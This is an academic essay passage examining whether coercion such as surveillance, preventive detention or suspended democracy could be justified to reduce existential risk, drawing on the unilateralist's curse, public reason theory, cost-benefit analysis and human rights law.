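Suppose that officials have 1,000 opportunities to use force against a possible threat of extinction, and that force would reduce the risk in only ten of them. They recognise nine of the ten, but wrongly believe that force would help in 297 of the other 990, so they use force 306 times. If each use does as much harm to people now alive as the loss of a million lives, the total harm is equivalent to 306 million lives. But if each success cuts the risk of extinction by 10^-8, and 10^16 future lives are at stake, the nine successes save 900 million lives in expectation. Judged by outcomes,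 calculating in each case is then better than following a rule against coercion, even though 97% of the officials' uses of force are mistaken.

The result changes if misplaced force also endangers humanity's future. If each mistake raises the risk of existential catastrophe by only 10^-9, the 297 mistakes lose almost three billion future lives. There are 33 mistakes for every success, so the rule does better whenever a mistake adds more than one thirty-third of the risk that a success removes. The size of the future again makes no difference, because gains and losses both grow in proportion to it. The consequentialist case for a firm rule therefore depends on the claims that officials often misjudge when force is needed and that their mistakes make existential catastrophe more likely.

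### Self-serving error and lost trust

In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives an evolutionary reason to expect many mistakes. He suggests that people have evolved to believe sincerely that they are seeking power for the good of the group, and then to use it for themselves. Because humans run on what he calls "corrupted hardware", a person's belief that seizing power would benefit everyone is poor evidence that it would. He therefore recommends a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe.

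Surveillance is a good example because the people who judge it necessary may also control it. The argument applies less to a short quarantine, which gives health officials little lasting power. Yudkowsky also accepts that creatures who overestimated the harm of acting in their own interest would need the opposite rule, and an official who mainly fears blame may well be too cautious.

He doesn't think the prohibitions are ultimate moral truths. He would not push one person in front of a train to save five, but he thinks a well-designed AI without the human weakness for power might be right to do so. His later proposal for airstrikes on data centres left the decision to governments acting under an international agreement, so it didn't invite individuals to make exceptions for themselves. But governments are made up of people with the same weakness, so this reduces the problem only if governments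 check one another.

Coercion can also destroy trust that prevents disasters. Suppose laboratories voluntarily report 90 of every 100 dangerous accidents. The government then starts detaining staff after accidents, and laboratories report only 60. If the police discover half of the other 40, the government learns of 80 accidents instead of 90. India's forced sterilisations may have had a similar effect on vaccination.

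Punishment does not always reduce trust, though. In Ostrom's Swiss village, grazing fines meant each farmer could be confident that his own restraint was worthwhile. The danger is greatest when people cannot predict whom the state will punish, or for what.

### Twenty actors with good intentions

Even people with no self-serving bias can cause harm if any one of them is free to act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that twenty countries can each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great. The twentieth expects the benefits to be larger, goes ahead and changes the climate for everybody.

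If each of n actors has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be justified, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 20 actors each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging that coercion is justified, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The actor with the most optimistic estimate determines what happens, although the average estimate may be accurate.

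The next table shows what would happen if several of the twenty actors had to agree. The last column assumes that each actor also has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a justified act.

| Actors who must agree | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a justified act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 8% | almost 100% |
| 11 (a majority) | about 1 in 2 billion | almost 100% |
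| All 20 | almost 0% | 36% |

A majority vote does very well on these assumptions, but requiring unanimity blocks most justified acts. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this danger too, citing the vetoes of the UN Security Council as an example. But voting helps much less if everyone makes the same mistake. If there is a 5% chance that one faulty intelligence report misleads all twenty, a majority will be wrong at least 5% of the time.

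They suggest several ways to avoid the curse. People can share their evidence, or allow for the possibility that they are the most enthusiastic member of the group. They can also defer to the law, hold a vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. People who take this last approach can still disagree, since they "comply in action, defy in thought".

Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may not support such conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them, and *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* adds that rational agents can allow for the curse in their own decisions. These replies do little to support coercion by individuals, because Ellsberg published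 information that others could check and debate, whereas somebody who bombs a laboratory gives its staff no chance to reply.

The unilateralist's curse can even support coercion by a group. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. A law against importing rabbits would have coerced Austin and prevented his unilateral mistake. A laboratory that runs a dangerous experiment against everyone else's judgement is in Austin's position, so the curse counts against vigilantes much more than against regulators.

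### Warnings before the FTX fraud

Several leading longtermists have warned their readers against using harmful means. In *The Precipice*, Ord advises them not to take drastic steps alone and never to act without integrity, since one person who did so could discredit the whole cause. MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that calculations that justify harmful acts by their good consequences are almost never correct in practice. He also thinks doing harm may be wrong even when it would lead to the best outcome.

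Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a September 2022 essay that maximising is perilous because people who maximise one thing will sacrifice others, and nobody understands the good well enough to be sure that the others don't matter. He wanted members of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can, to temper that aim with moderation and respect for other views.

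Two months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had gone into finance to earn money for charity after a conversation with MacAskill, and had become one of the largest donors to longtermist projects. He had also taken billions of dollars from FTX's customers. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024.

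Caroline Ellison, who ran Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing fit that view. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a hypothetical bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. After ten rounds of double or nothing, the expected value would be 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anything still existed would be about one in 840.

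Longtermism may not explain why Bankman-Fried stole, since he agreed in messages to a Vox reporter after FTX collapsed that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. But the case does show how little published warnings achieve without outside control. The executive who took over FTX in bankruptcy said he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. Independent directors and competent accountants could have discovered the missing money whether or not Bankman-Fried's utilitarianism was sincere.

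### Could coercion cause the catastrophe?

A permanent tyranny would be worse than fraud or broken trust, because it would itself be an existential catastrophe. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan observed that totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China weakened when new leaders lost faith in it, partly because they could see richer and freer countries. Better surveillance, genetic selection for obedience and longer lives for rulers might prevent change from within, and a world government would leave no freer countries for comparison.

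Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if only one country is left. If such a tyranny would be as bad as extinction, and unification accounts for the whole difference between those last two estimates, uniting the world would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points to break even. That is more than Ord's estimate of the total existential risk over the next hundred years.

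Caplan described his figures as guesswork, and the comparison is rough because his period is ten times as long as Ord's. A conqueror might also unite the world because he was already a totalitarian, in which case totalitarianism would have led to unification, rather than the reverse. The argument is much stronger against a world government than against surveillance in one democracy that its neighbours can criticise. A lasting regime could still do great damage without being totalitarian, as in MacAskill and Assadi's example of a permanent 5% loss.

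Bostrom's critics also doubt that a government with a panopticon would use it to prevent disasters. Its wish to stay in power would give it reasons to crush dissent, suppress inventions that might strengthen its rivals and develop dangerous weapons of its own. Bostrom himself suggests that a global authority could keep nuclear weapons to deter states from breaking away. Governments also don't always solve problems they have the power to solve. Many could abolish their fossil fuel subsidies but choose to keep them.

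Some of these critics would rather speed up invention than control it. They expect most dangerous technologies to have antidotes, such as cheap vaccines against an engineered virus, and they think free societies will find them sooner. Drawing several balls from Bostrom's urn at once can bring out a danger and its antidote together. This defence is weaker, because the order still matters. If a dangerous technology has three possible antidotes, and the four inventions appear in random order, the danger comes first a quarter of the time. With ten such technologies, each with its own three antidotes, there is a 94% chance that at least one danger comes first. Faster research would shorten the wait for a vaccine, but the vaccine would still have to reach billions of people after a single person had released the virus.

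### Freedom now and later

Schmidt (2023), in *The Freedom of Future People*, defends "long-term liberalism", the view that freedom should be a central goal of policy and that people should often be especially concerned with freedom in the far future. He measures freedom by the options people can actually take. He argues that free societies learn from experiments in different ways of living, and that those lessons can benefit every later generation. He adds that uncertainty about what later generations will value is a further reason to leave them options.

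Schmidt accepts some restrictions on people alive today. Measures against climate change may limit what they can drive or eat, for example, but may also preserve more options for people who come later. Germany's Constitutional Court used similar reasoning in 2021, when it ruled against the government's climate law because it left too much of the burden of cutting emissions to the future.

He also asks whether the freedom of trillions of future people would "swamp" the freedom of people today. It seems it could. If everyone now alive loses 1% of their freedom to the surveillance programme, instead of 1% of a life, and 10^16 future people would be equally free, the programme still breaks even if it cuts the risk by one in 125 million.

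Schmidt answers that in practice the two goals usually converge. Institutions tend to persist, so a society that wants to be free later should normally protect freedom now, and promises of a temporary dictatorship have turned out badly. Reducing catastrophic risk can also make people freer today. He gives the example of a woman whose partner intends to play Russian roulette with her while she sleeps. Even before the partner pulls the trigger, she has less freedom, because she is less likely to be able to carry out her plans.

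The Russian roulette example can support surveillance as well as oppose it. If a panopticon greatly reduced the risk of extinction, people would be more likely to live long enough to use the options they had left. Schmidt claims only that most measures against catastrophic risk also protect present freedom. Preventive detention and universal surveillance may be exceptions. He acknowledges that whether future freedom in principle outweighs present freedom depends on unsettled questions in population ethics and decision theory.

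### Secret exceptions

None of these reasons supports a rule without exceptions. Suppose an official learns that a laboratory will release a lethal virus tonight unless she detains its staff without a warrant. Anyone who supports a rule only for its good results has a reason to break it when the results of following it would be bad enough. Railton rejects the kind of consequentialism that requires people to follow the best set of rules even when the result is disastrous.

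Open exceptions may weaken the rule, because other officials will copy them. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick concluded in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that an act may therefore be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly. He added that people should keep this opinion comparatively secret too. His view would allow a government to announce that it never detains innocent people while a few trusted officials detain them in emergencies.

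Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. In it, an elite knows the real justification for the rules and hides it from the people who live under them. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick's conclusion in a 2010 article. Railton likewise sees no reason why people must always be able to announce a moral theory in public. He thinks this requirement begs the question, because it exempts the act of announcing a theory from judgement by its consequences.

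Williams's objection may not persuade committed consequentialists, but they have a practical reason to distrust secret exceptions. If twenty officials each keep a private exception for emergencies, and each has an independent 5% chance of misusing it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because the officials cannot ask outsiders to check their reasoning. Once citizens learn that such exceptions exist, they have less reason to believe any official promise.

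Secrecy is easiest to defend when an explanation would spread the danger, as with "easy nukes". Bostrom and colleagues recognise that the disputed act can be publishing information. This is a reason to restrict who hears the evidence, but it doesn't justify letting one person decide, because a small court or committee could examine the evidence in private.

### Who can hold officials to the rule?

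One answer is to keep the prohibition and hold officials accountable for breaking it. In 1999 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that interrogators had no authority to use physical force on suspects. It left open the possibility that an interrogator who used force in an emergency could plead necessity if charged. Israeli human rights lawyers later complained that the security service was treating this defence as permission in advance.

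Punishment after the event would also fail to deter someone who believed the seven-step argument. Twenty years in prison is a quarter of an eighty-year life. With 10^16 future lives at stake, an official who counted her own suffering equally with everyone else's would accept that sentence for any reduction in risk greater than one in 40 quadrillion. The threat of prison may stop a self-interested official, but anyone this confident in the calculation needs to face a check before she acts.

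Suppose that three independent bodies must approve each use of force, that each body decides wrongly 5% of the time, and that only 100 out of 100,000 proposals are justified.

| Decision procedure | Justified proposals approved | Unjustified proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute prohibition | 0 | 0 |
| One body decides | 95 | 4,995 |
| Three bodies must agree | 86 | 12 |

Requiring all three bodies to agree blocks nine more justified proposals than leaving the decision to one body, but it also stops nearly 5,000 mistakes. It also gives better results than an absolute prohibition, unless an average mistake adds about seven times as much risk as an average success removes. On these assumptions, a consequentialist should not let any one person decide on coercion, but she shouldn't rule coercion out altogether.

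Real institutions are rarely so independent. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected 11 of almost 34,000 surveillance applications. Its defenders point out that judges often make the government change a request before they approve it. But the court had allowed the government to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The public discovered this only when Edward Snowden leaked an order in 2013. Two years later a federal appeals court, after hearing both sides in public, ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme.

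The danger of lock-in is a reason to limit how long any emergency power lasts, so that a mistake becomes permanent only if officials keep renewing it. A new government or legislature can reconsider the evidence before each renewal. However, an expiry date can't stop a legislature from keeping the power, as the end of France's terrorism emergency showed.

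## Can such coercion be justified to everyone subject to it?

Independent checks and expiry dates can stop officials from misusing a power, but a citizen who thinks the power was wrong from the start may still see no reason to accept it. Many political philosophers hold that a government owes its citizens a justification for coercive law that all reasonable citizens could accept, a requirement they call public reason. If they are right, the seven-step argument could be sound and still be an improper basis for law.

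### Rawls's principle of legitimacy

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known version in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought people who reason freely will always disagree about religion and morality, even when they are honest and careful, because the evidence is complex and their experiences differ. His liberal principle of legitimacy therefore allows a government to use its power only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, can reasonably be expected to endorse. Citizens need not actually consent, and someone who denies that others are his equals has no veto.

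Rawls also limited the evidence citizens should use when arguing about constitutional essentials and basic justice to common sense and uncontroversial scientific findings. A health minister may argue from the fact that measles spreads through the air, but not from scripture, utilitarianism or, in one of Rawls's examples, elaborate economic theories that economists dispute. Philosophers disagree about whether these limits also cover ordinary laws, but universal surveillance and preventive detention affect basic liberties, so the limits apply to them on either view.

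*Does Convergence Liberalism Risk Anarchy?* (Schultz-Bergin, 2021) distinguishes two models of public reason. The consensus model, a version of which Jonathan Quong defends, requires a law to be supported by reasons that all reasonable citizens share, while the convergence model, which Gerald Gaus defended, requires only that each citizen have a sufficient reason of her own. Suppose a law makes laboratories lock up their smallpox samples. A Catholic might accept it because life is sacred, and a utilitarian because it raises expected well-being. Those separate reasons would be enough for Gaus, but Quong would also want a reason that both of them recognise, such as the danger to everybody's health.

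If any citizen could veto any law, hardly any law would survive. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2024) describes how Quong and Gaus avoid this. Quong counts people as reasonable only if they accept core liberal commitments. Gaus requires only that each person think a law better than having no law on the subject, even if she would prefer a different one.

### Premises that reasonable people reject

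The astronomical argument is weak under both models because reasonable citizens dispute its premises. Its claims about how to value unborn lives, add up welfare and weigh tiny chances are philosophical doctrines with able defenders and critics. No uncontroversial science supports its claims about very small cuts in risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar reason for keeping such figures out of AI policy. Under Quong's model, a government can't appeal to any of these claims, so it can't count the 10^16 future lives when justifying coercion.

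Under Gaus's model, a longtermist may count those lives when deciding whether she can accept a law, but she can't count them on her neighbour's behalf. Suppose the neighbour cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway. The illustrative surveillance programme would burden the neighbour as much as losing almost ten months of life. If it cuts the risk of extinction by 10^-8 and she has forty years left, her expected gain is about 13 seconds of life. She would therefore rather have no such law, and her objection is enough to block it.

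Barrett and Schmidt reject the possible longtermist reply that anyone who ignores future generations is unreasonable. They point out that ordinary people and professional philosophers both hold views on which we have no obligations to far-future people, and they think a person is reasonable if there is a significant probability that she is right. Cremer and Kemp's complaint about a small group with contested commitments has the same basis. But none of this shows that the disputed claims are false or affects arguments for coercion that don't rely on them.

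### What the living would pay to stay alive

Nearly everybody wants to avoid being killed, whatever they believe about future generations. In their chapter *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (revised 2025), Shulman and Thornley base their case for preventing catastrophes on this interest. They think the usual longtermist argument "overshoots", because it would have governments impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk. A democratic government that tried this would lose its voters' support. Shulman and Thornley instead propose cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use for road safety and pollution.

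They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Toby Ord puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

That is about 1.85% a decade. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each person would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in the catastrophe. The average American's chance of dying this way within ten years is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

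Shulman and Thornley suggest a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by 0.055 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 lives among 330 million people. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

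About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if later generations are given no weight. The authors find it more reasonable to assume that the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, with each life valued at $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%. On those assumptions, the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

The weak point is the estimate that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence, and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is still a guess, though a modest one. On their most cautious figures, the package would have to remove about a thirtieth of the risk to break even.

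The case for preventing pandemics is firmer. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad happens about once a century. Lowering the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. This calculation fits Rawls's limits on evidence much better because it uses the observed frequency of pandemics instead of a forecast of something unprecedented, although one event a century is a small sample.

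### Almost as much safety

Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations. Their main reason is that the best ways of protecting humanity's future also save living people cheaply. Extra measures would achieve less, partly because each measure leaves less risk for the next to reduce.

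They give an example with invented figures. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Making research safer could halve the chance of an outbreak, which would reduce the overall risk by half a percentage point. But if monitoring had already halved the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, safer research would reduce the overall risk by only a quarter of a point.

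Some will object that even a small difference in risk matters. If a strict longtermist policy removed just 0.01 percentage points more risk than the policy citizens can accept, the difference would be worth 10^12 lives on Bostrom's Earth-bound figure. Shulman and Thornley answer that longtermists should still commit to the policy their fellow citizens can accept, in private as well as in public, because people who suspect them of wanting to go further may exclude them from government, which would leave both present and future generations worse off.

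Longtermists can still try to persuade people. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for the far future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors might rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents considered human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% among people asked to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% among those also asked to suppose that future life would be much better. So most people do not start out accepting the astronomical premise, though more may come to accept it when prompted to consider the long term.

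Almost nothing in the package is coercive except the taxes that fund it, about $120 a year per American. The same method gives a much less favourable result for surveillance. Suppose a scheme made ten years of everybody's life 1% worse, equivalent to losing about 36 days each. If each death takes away forty years of life and the catastrophe kills five people in nine, the scheme must cut the risk of catastrophe over the decade by 0.45 percentage points for its benefit to equal that loss.

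A panopticon is best suited to stopping individuals and small groups, such as terrorists planning an engineered pandemic. Ord estimates the risk from such pandemics at 3% over a century, or 0.3 percentage points a decade, so the scheme would fail even if it prevented all of them. It could pass if the risk were at least 50% higher. Ord's figure covers only existential catastrophes, and Shulman and Thornley think the risk of a pandemic that kills 5 billion people is higher. But their cheaper measures would already have removed part of that risk.

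### Do future people belong to the public?

A longtermist can object that all these calculations take only living people into account. Excluding unborn people isn't neutral, because the view that they don't matter is as contested as the view that they do. Barrett and Schmidt similarly criticize the consensus model, saying that a government that uses only shared moral reasons treats every other moral reason as if it were certainly mistaken.

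Schmidt and Barrett, in their earlier survey of political philosophy, report Tyler John's argument that governments owe legitimacy to future people too. John argues that governments must answer to their present subjects because they coerce or dominate them, and that they do the same to later generations. Ludvig Beckman replies that present governments don't rule future people, who can repeal the laws they inherit. That is a good answer for a tax or a speed limit, but future people could not repeal a permanent surveillance state.

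Including future people among those to whom coercion must be justified counts against permanent coercion, since they would be subject to it, but does little to support coercion to prevent extinction, because people who never exist are not subject to anybody's laws. A survey by Eric Martinez and Christoph Winter found that most legal professionals and laypeople think the law should protect future people much more than it does. Someone can agree and still deny that the law should force present people to ensure that future people exist.

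Democracy raises the same problem of who counts. Some theorists would give a say to everyone a decision affects, and others to everyone it binds. But policies that affect later generations also change which people are born, so it is unclear whether they make any particular person better or worse off. John Halstead argues that nearly all major theories of democracy allow good outcomes to outweigh fair procedures when the moral stakes are very high. If he is right, astronomical stakes might justify ignoring the voters.

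Schmidt and Barrett doubt that ignoring the people subject to coercion would help the future. The only systematic attempt they know of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals found a strong positive correlation between that performance and democracy. The correlation doesn't prove that democracy is the cause, but it gives no support to suspending elections for the sake of later generations. Schmidt and Barrett also object to Mittiga's view that high stakes can make emergency powers legitimate. Most theorists accept that a state can lose legitimacy by acting very badly, but few think it can gain legitimacy by doing enough good.

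### Leaving people free can expose others to danger

Suppose a company plans an experiment that its neighbours believe could kill them, and the government doesn't stop it. The neighbours never accepted that risk. If they break into the laboratory to stop the experiment, the police will arrest them, so the government is already using force on the company's side. The government can't defend its inaction merely by saying it has coerced nobody.

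*The Coherence of Public Reason* (2018) contrasts two models for such cases. On the coercion model, a law can coerce people only if it can be justified to all reasonable people. This risks anarchy, since a single reasonable objector can block a ban that protects everybody else. On the reasons model, a government sets aside the disputed reasons and decides on the ones that remain. It could ignore the 10^16 future lives and still ban the experiment because of the danger to the neighbours. However, people also dispute the rule that disputed reasons should be set aside, so the rule may fail its own test.

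The reasons model seems better suited to catastrophic risk. An owner's refusal to accept a safety law is a weak reason to let him endanger people who have not accepted the danger. But under this model the government must still show that the danger is real and that the law would reduce it.

Barrett and Schmidt treat the choice between action and inaction as a problem of moral uncertainty. A government can err by enforcing a law that is wrong or by failing to enforce one that is right. They give several reasons to be especially careful about enforcement. When reasonable people reject a law, they have a fair chance of being right. Many moral theories say that coercion needs a special justification, while no plausible theory says that about leaving people alone. And if the standard for laws is as low as Gaus's, the laws that fail it are mostly ones that somebody regards as very bad.

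Barrett and Schmidt find that disaster-prevention laws can fail even such a low standard when people disagree about whether some group counts morally, though the laws might otherwise be expected to pass because no reasonable person rejects the laws needed to avoid widespread death. One of their examples is a meat tax that would greatly reduce animal suffering but that some people reject because they think animals have no moral status. They see the same problem with far-future people. They conclude that public justification should carry great weight, but that high stakes can override it and that it should count for less when the objections are fewer or milder.

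That conclusion is risky here because Barrett and Schmidt assume that governments should maximise expected choiceworthiness. Under that rule, 1% confidence in the long-term view was enough to justify detaining a suspect, so the protection would disappear whenever a government cited 10^16 lives. Barrett and Schmidt suggest that later work should consider bargaining between moral theories, and bargaining often gave the rights view a veto on force.

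The meat tax also differs from most coercion against extinction because its effect is easier to predict. A government can be fairly sure that eating less meat means fewer animals in factory farms, but it can't be sure that mass surveillance lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10^-8 rather than raising it. Someone who accepts Barrett and Schmidt's exception for high stakes could therefore refuse to apply it to a measure until the government knew that the measure would help.

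### Would Rawls's own parties give up democracy?

In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, the philosophers Porter and Gibbons use Rawls's theory to challenge democracy itself, without relying on astronomical numbers. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides their wealth, talents, beliefs and generation. He argued that they would require equal basic liberties, including one vote for each person.

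Porter and Gibbons reply that people who might belong to any generation would want earlier generations to have kept existential risk low. They would also know that voters have little incentive to learn about politics or correct their prejudices, because one vote rarely matters, and that politicians concentrate on the next election. It is therefore doubtful that democracy always minimises existential risk, so these people have reason to remove democracy from the requirements of justice.

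The parties would let societies experiment with systems that protect the other basic liberties, such as giving more power to better-informed citizens or choosing legislators by lot, but they would not choose a dictatorship. Porter and Gibbons say the parties' reason is significant but may not be decisive. They leave aside Rawls's argument that equal votes support citizens' self-respect.

Porter and Gibbons answer the objection that citizens of a just society might be wiser than today's voters by pointing out that Rawls himself assumed people's knowledge and judgement would remain limited. To the objection that courts and supermajority rules might restrain short-sighted majorities, they reply that democracies that have them still do very little about existential risk. Proposed reforms include official guardians for future generations, quotas for young legislators and chambers of randomly chosen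 citizens. Porter and Gibbons think the chambers are the most promising, but suspect that some less democratic body might do better.

Other defenders of democracy appeal to the wisdom of crowds. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each of 1,001 independent voters has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 74% of the time, but if each has a 49% chance, that falls to 26%. Porter and Gibbons believe that most voters are less than 50% likely to be right on many important political questions, and add that existential risk is hardly ever on the ballot. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that experts may not be much better than voters at judging existential risk, in which case a diverse crowd may still be the best judge available.

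The argument's weakness is that its premise applies to almost everything. It is equally doubtful that free speech or freedom of conscience always minimises existential risk. Porter and Gibbons accept that their reasoning might require further changes to Rawls's principles, so those changes could eventually extend to the liberties that protect people from detention.

Porter and Gibbons's experiments may also be hard to reverse, because citizens who lose the vote lose their safest way to end a failed experiment. Porter and Gibbons count permanent oppression as an existential catastrophe, and cautious parties might insist on equal votes to guard against it. Porter and Gibbons are right that nobody has properly tested liberal alternatives to democracy, since most existing non-democracies are authoritarian. But a country could start with advisory assemblies chosen by lot, which would provide some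 evidence without taking away anybody's vote.

### Coercion without the astronomical premise

Governments can justify a good deal of coercion even without the premise about future lives. The next table applies Rawls's limits on evidence to measures meant to protect people alive today.

| Measure | Evidence | Can a government justify it to everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes for vaccines and disease monitoring | Past pandemics and what they cost | Yes |
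| Safety rules for laboratories with dangerous pathogens | Recorded leaks and infections | Yes |
| Short quarantine during an outbreak | Observed spread of the disease | Yes, if the disease is serious enough |
| Worldwide halt to AI training | Forecasts of disaster by 2100 that range from 0.12% to 20% | Not while reasonable people disagree this much |
| Universal surveillance | No measured effect on catastrophic risk | No |
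| Detaining people on a 1% suspicion | "Unreliable indicators", in Bostrom's example | No |

These verdicts could change if "easy nukes" destroyed several cities, or if the dispute over AI narrowed. For now, requiring companies to report dangerous test results would be easier to justify than a halt, because it would place a small burden on a few firms and give everyone better evidence.

Waiting for agreement has sometimes been safe enough. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer, and manufacturers disputed it for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases. But if a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to agree afterward. That gives living people a reason to accept inspections and other mild, reversible measures before the science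 is settled, but a much weaker reason to accept measures that would be hard to undo if the warning turned out to be wrong.

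## What would human rights law allow?

Whether a measure complies with human rights law is a separate question from whether every reasonable citizen could accept it. Human rights treaties bind governments whatever their voters want. The most widely accepted treaty on civil liberties is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN adopted in 1966 and more than 170 states have joined. Forty-six European states also belong to the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which a court in Strasbourg enforces. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it, so about a sixth of the people under a worldwide panopticon could not rely on the Covenant's protections.

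Both treaties give governments two ways to restrict rights. Ordinary limits, such as the public health exception to freedom of movement, apply at all times. Derogation allows a state to formally and temporarily suspend some treaty rights in a public emergency.

### Limits in normal times

In 1984 thirty-one experts in international law met in Siracusa to work out what the Covenant's clauses require. Their conclusions, published as the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), are influential but not binding. Under these principles, an ordinary limit on a right must have a basis in national law, meet a pressing public need, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate to it. The state must use the least restrictive means that will work and bears the burden of justifying them.

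A short quarantine can pass this test without any emergency. The European Convention lists preventing the spread of infectious diseases among its permitted grounds for detention, but the authorities have to try milder measures first. Sweden kept a man with HIV in hospital against his will for about eighteen months in total. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the Strasbourg court ruled against Sweden, partly because officials had not shown that milder measures would be insufficient.

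Ordinary limits on rights can also cover disasters. In *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, concluded that the usual powers to restrict movement and assembly are generally enough during natural catastrophes and major industrial accidents. A state would therefore have no reason to suspend those rights.

### What derogation requires

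Article 4 of the Covenant sets four main conditions for a derogation:

- A public emergency must threaten the life of the nation, and the state must officially proclaim it.
- The measures may go only as far as the situation strictly requires.
- They must be consistent with the state's other obligations under international law.
- They must not discriminate solely on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin.

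The state must also tell the other parties immediately which rights it has suspended and why. Article 15 of the European Convention is similar but has no separate clause on discrimination.

The UN Human Rights Committee adds that derogations must be exceptional and temporary, and that each measure needs its own justification. The Siracusa Principles require an actual or imminent danger that affects the whole population, and they rule out measures based merely on "an apprehension of potential danger". A one-in-six chance of catastrophe over the next hundred years would be grave enough, but hard to call imminent. A measure that cut the risk by 10^-8 would be even harder to call strictly required.

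A state can never suspend certain rights. Under the Covenant, these include the right to life, freedom from torture and from medical experiments without consent, freedom from slavery, protection against retroactive criminal laws, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The Siracusa experts wrote that these hold "even for the asserted purpose of preserving the life of the nation". Compulsory moral enhancement would therefore be unlawful while the drugs were experimental, and would probably violate freedom of thought even once they were safe. Forced sterilisation can also violate an absolute right. In *V.C. v. Slovakia* (2011), the Strasbourg court held that sterilising a woman without her informed consent was inhuman and degrading treatment. (India joined the Covenant only in 1979, after the Emergency.)

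The list omits privacy, free movement and the right to liberty, so states may sometimes suspend the rights that surveillance and detention infringe. The UN Human Rights Committee limits this power by holding that no emergency excuses arbitrary imprisonment or collective punishment, and that detainees must always be able to ask a court to rule without delay on their detention. The Siracusa Principles also reject indefinite detention.

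### Lawless and the Greek colonels

Ireland held Gerard Lawless without trial from July to December 1957 because it suspected him of working with the Irish Republican Army. In 1961 the European Court of Human Rights found that his detention did not fit the Convention's right to liberty, which permits detention to prevent an offence only for the purpose of bringing the person before a judge. The Court reasoned that a government could otherwise indefinitely detain anyone it suspected of intending to commit a crime.

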